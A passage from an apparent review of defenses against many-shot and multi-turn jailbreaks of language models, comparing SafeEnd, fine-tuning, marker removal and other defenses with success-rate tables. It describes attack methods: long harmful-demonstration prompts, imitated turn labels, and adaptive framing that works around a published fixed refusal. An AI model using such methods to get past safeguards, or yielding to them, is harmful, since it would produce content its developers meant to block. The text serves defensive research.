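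Anil and colleagues' simplified model of in-context learning has a similar problem. One component of the model averages all the examples with equal weight, which is enough to produce a power law. One refusal after 256 harmful demonstrations would make up only 0.4% of that average, but SafeEnd's results at that length suggest that real models give much more weight to the latest text.

A simpler explanation is that a refusal directly before the response triggers a tendency the model already has. The prompt also ends with a question that has already been answered, so the model might repeat the refusal or lose track of the user's request. A judge would count either response as safe. These errors can't explain the whole effect, because Llama solved 77.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with the refusal in place and 78.1% without it. The model must usually have answered the user's question rather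 than the added one.

SafeEnd would be awkward to use with a base model. In a prompt like URIAL, the model answers the last open query. If the software adds another query and its refusal after the user's request, the request is no longer the last open query, and the model may invent a new one. The software could repeat the request at the end, but it would first have to find it in a message that might contain hundreds of imitation exchanges. A short reminder just before the answer heading would avoid this problem. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on a base model.

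### Gaps in the SafeEnd tests

The size of the improvement at 32 demonstrations is uncertain because the paper gives two undefended rates for Qwen at that length, 39.5% and 22.0%. If the lower one is right, SafeEnd reduced Qwen's rate by about 19 points rather than 36. If Llama's 63.5% is also a peak from a longer attack, a refusal at the start may have helped even less than it seems. The rates with SafeEnd are low whichever undefended rates are correct.

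The test of position also left out the case where a refusal comes between the last harmful demonstration and the user's request. Without it, the results can't separate the benefit of a refusal being recent from the benefit of it coming after the request. This case matters most for base models, because it could leave the user's request as the last unanswered query.

The format of the attack may also have helped SafeEnd. For consistency, the researchers began every harmful question in the demonstrations with the same three words. The question in the added refusal begins with those words too, so the model may have easily recognized it as part of the same series. A refusal in a different format might interrupt the pattern less. However, the results on Crescendo suggest that a close match is unnecessary, since that attack does not use such a series.

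SafeEnd reduced the success rates of two similar multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to 0.0% in all 16 cases, which covered four models and two sets of requests. The success rates of the two many-shot attacks stayed between 3.5% and 4.9%. The uniform multi-turn results are surprising, and people should check some of LlamaGuard-3's verdicts, because a model that loses track of a long conversation would also get a perfect safety score.

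The main limitation is that the results include no attack designed to overcome the added refusal. SafeEnd uses one fixed example, which the paper prints in full. A user who knows this text can write the rest of the prompt around it, for instance by framing the whole conversation so that a refusal at the end is no longer evidence of how the model will respond next. Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

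Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses against three automated attacks, optimizing the attacks first on an undefended Gemini and then on the defended model. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. Where it did worse, they suspect that the defense made the search for a successful attack harder without making the model safe. SafeEnd's 4% is therefore best read as a result for attackers who do not know about the defense.

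### Retraining the model

Chen and colleagues also compared SafeEnd with other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of them, MTSA and MUSE, are the training methods described earlier. A third, the perplexity filter, rejects prompts containing text to which the model assigns very low probability, and a fourth, goal prioritization, generates five responses and ranks them.

| Defense | Many-shot success on HarmBench (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Added time |
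|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5 | 77.5 | 0.9 s per query |
| Ten safe examples | 55.0 | 77.2 | 0.3 s per query |
| Goal prioritization | 52.0 | 76.5 | 7.5 s per query |
| MTSA | 28.0 | 74.8 | 5.5 h of training |
| MUSE | 25.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 h of training |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 77.8 | 0.05 s per query |

The two training methods protected Llama much better than the older prompt-based defenses but reduced its mathematics score more. Both are designed for multi-turn attacks in general, so the comparison does not show how well training can work against many-shot attacks.

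In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against that attack and used two defenses. Panickssery had also worked on the study by Anil and colleagues.

The first defense was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, which ended in a refusal or, when the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting users, in a polite answer. The rest were normal conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The second defense, input sanitization, removes the official markers for user and assistant turns from the user's text, so an attacker has to imitate them with made-up labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used such labels.

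Two language models judged the responses to the longest attacks, which had 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of questions. The table gives the average percentage of responses that they judged inappropriate.

| Attack | No defense | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set used in training | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
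| Harmful questions, third set | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly stopped all four attacks, including two whose questions came from sources not used in the fine-tuning. Removing the markers was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this simple step worked so well partly because a small model has trouble recognizing unfamiliar labels as turns in a conversation. A larger model might recognize them.

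Fine-tuning also reduced the effect of adding demonstrations. With both defenses, additional demonstrations no longer made harmful responses more likely on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the harmful questions from the training source, they still did, but by less than with marker removal alone.

This contradicts the finding by Anil and colleagues that such training leaves the slope almost unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the attacks with made-up labels in their training data. Without those attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond what it had seen. But Anil and colleagues also trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested no attacks longer than those in their training data. The flatter curve may therefore result from training on long attacks and might not continue beyond them.

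One reason for caution is that Ackerman and Panickssery expect attacks to start working again on the harmful questions from the training source at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But the study of long-context attacks discussed earlier ran prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, so an attack of this length would fit, and researchers could test the projection.

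The side effects were mostly small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which was not statistically significant. It also learned an artificial task from examples as well as the original model did. This eases the concern that preventing the attack would damage in-context learning in general, though it is only one task. But in long, ordinary conversations, the two judges preferred the original model's answers in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%.

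Developers can also use defensive prompts to generate training data. To make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to prompt injection, Shi and colleagues collected successful attacks and ran them again with the warning at the end of the prompt. They then trained the model on the responses in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They report that this made attacks harder without noticeably reducing the model's other abilities, but they don't consider training sufficient by itself, because developers can't anticipate every attack.

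An operator could try the same approach on a base model, using a safety prompt and a closing reminder to produce the training responses. Like context distillation, this would move some of the protection from the prompt into the weights, where a user's examples can't delete it but may still overcome it.
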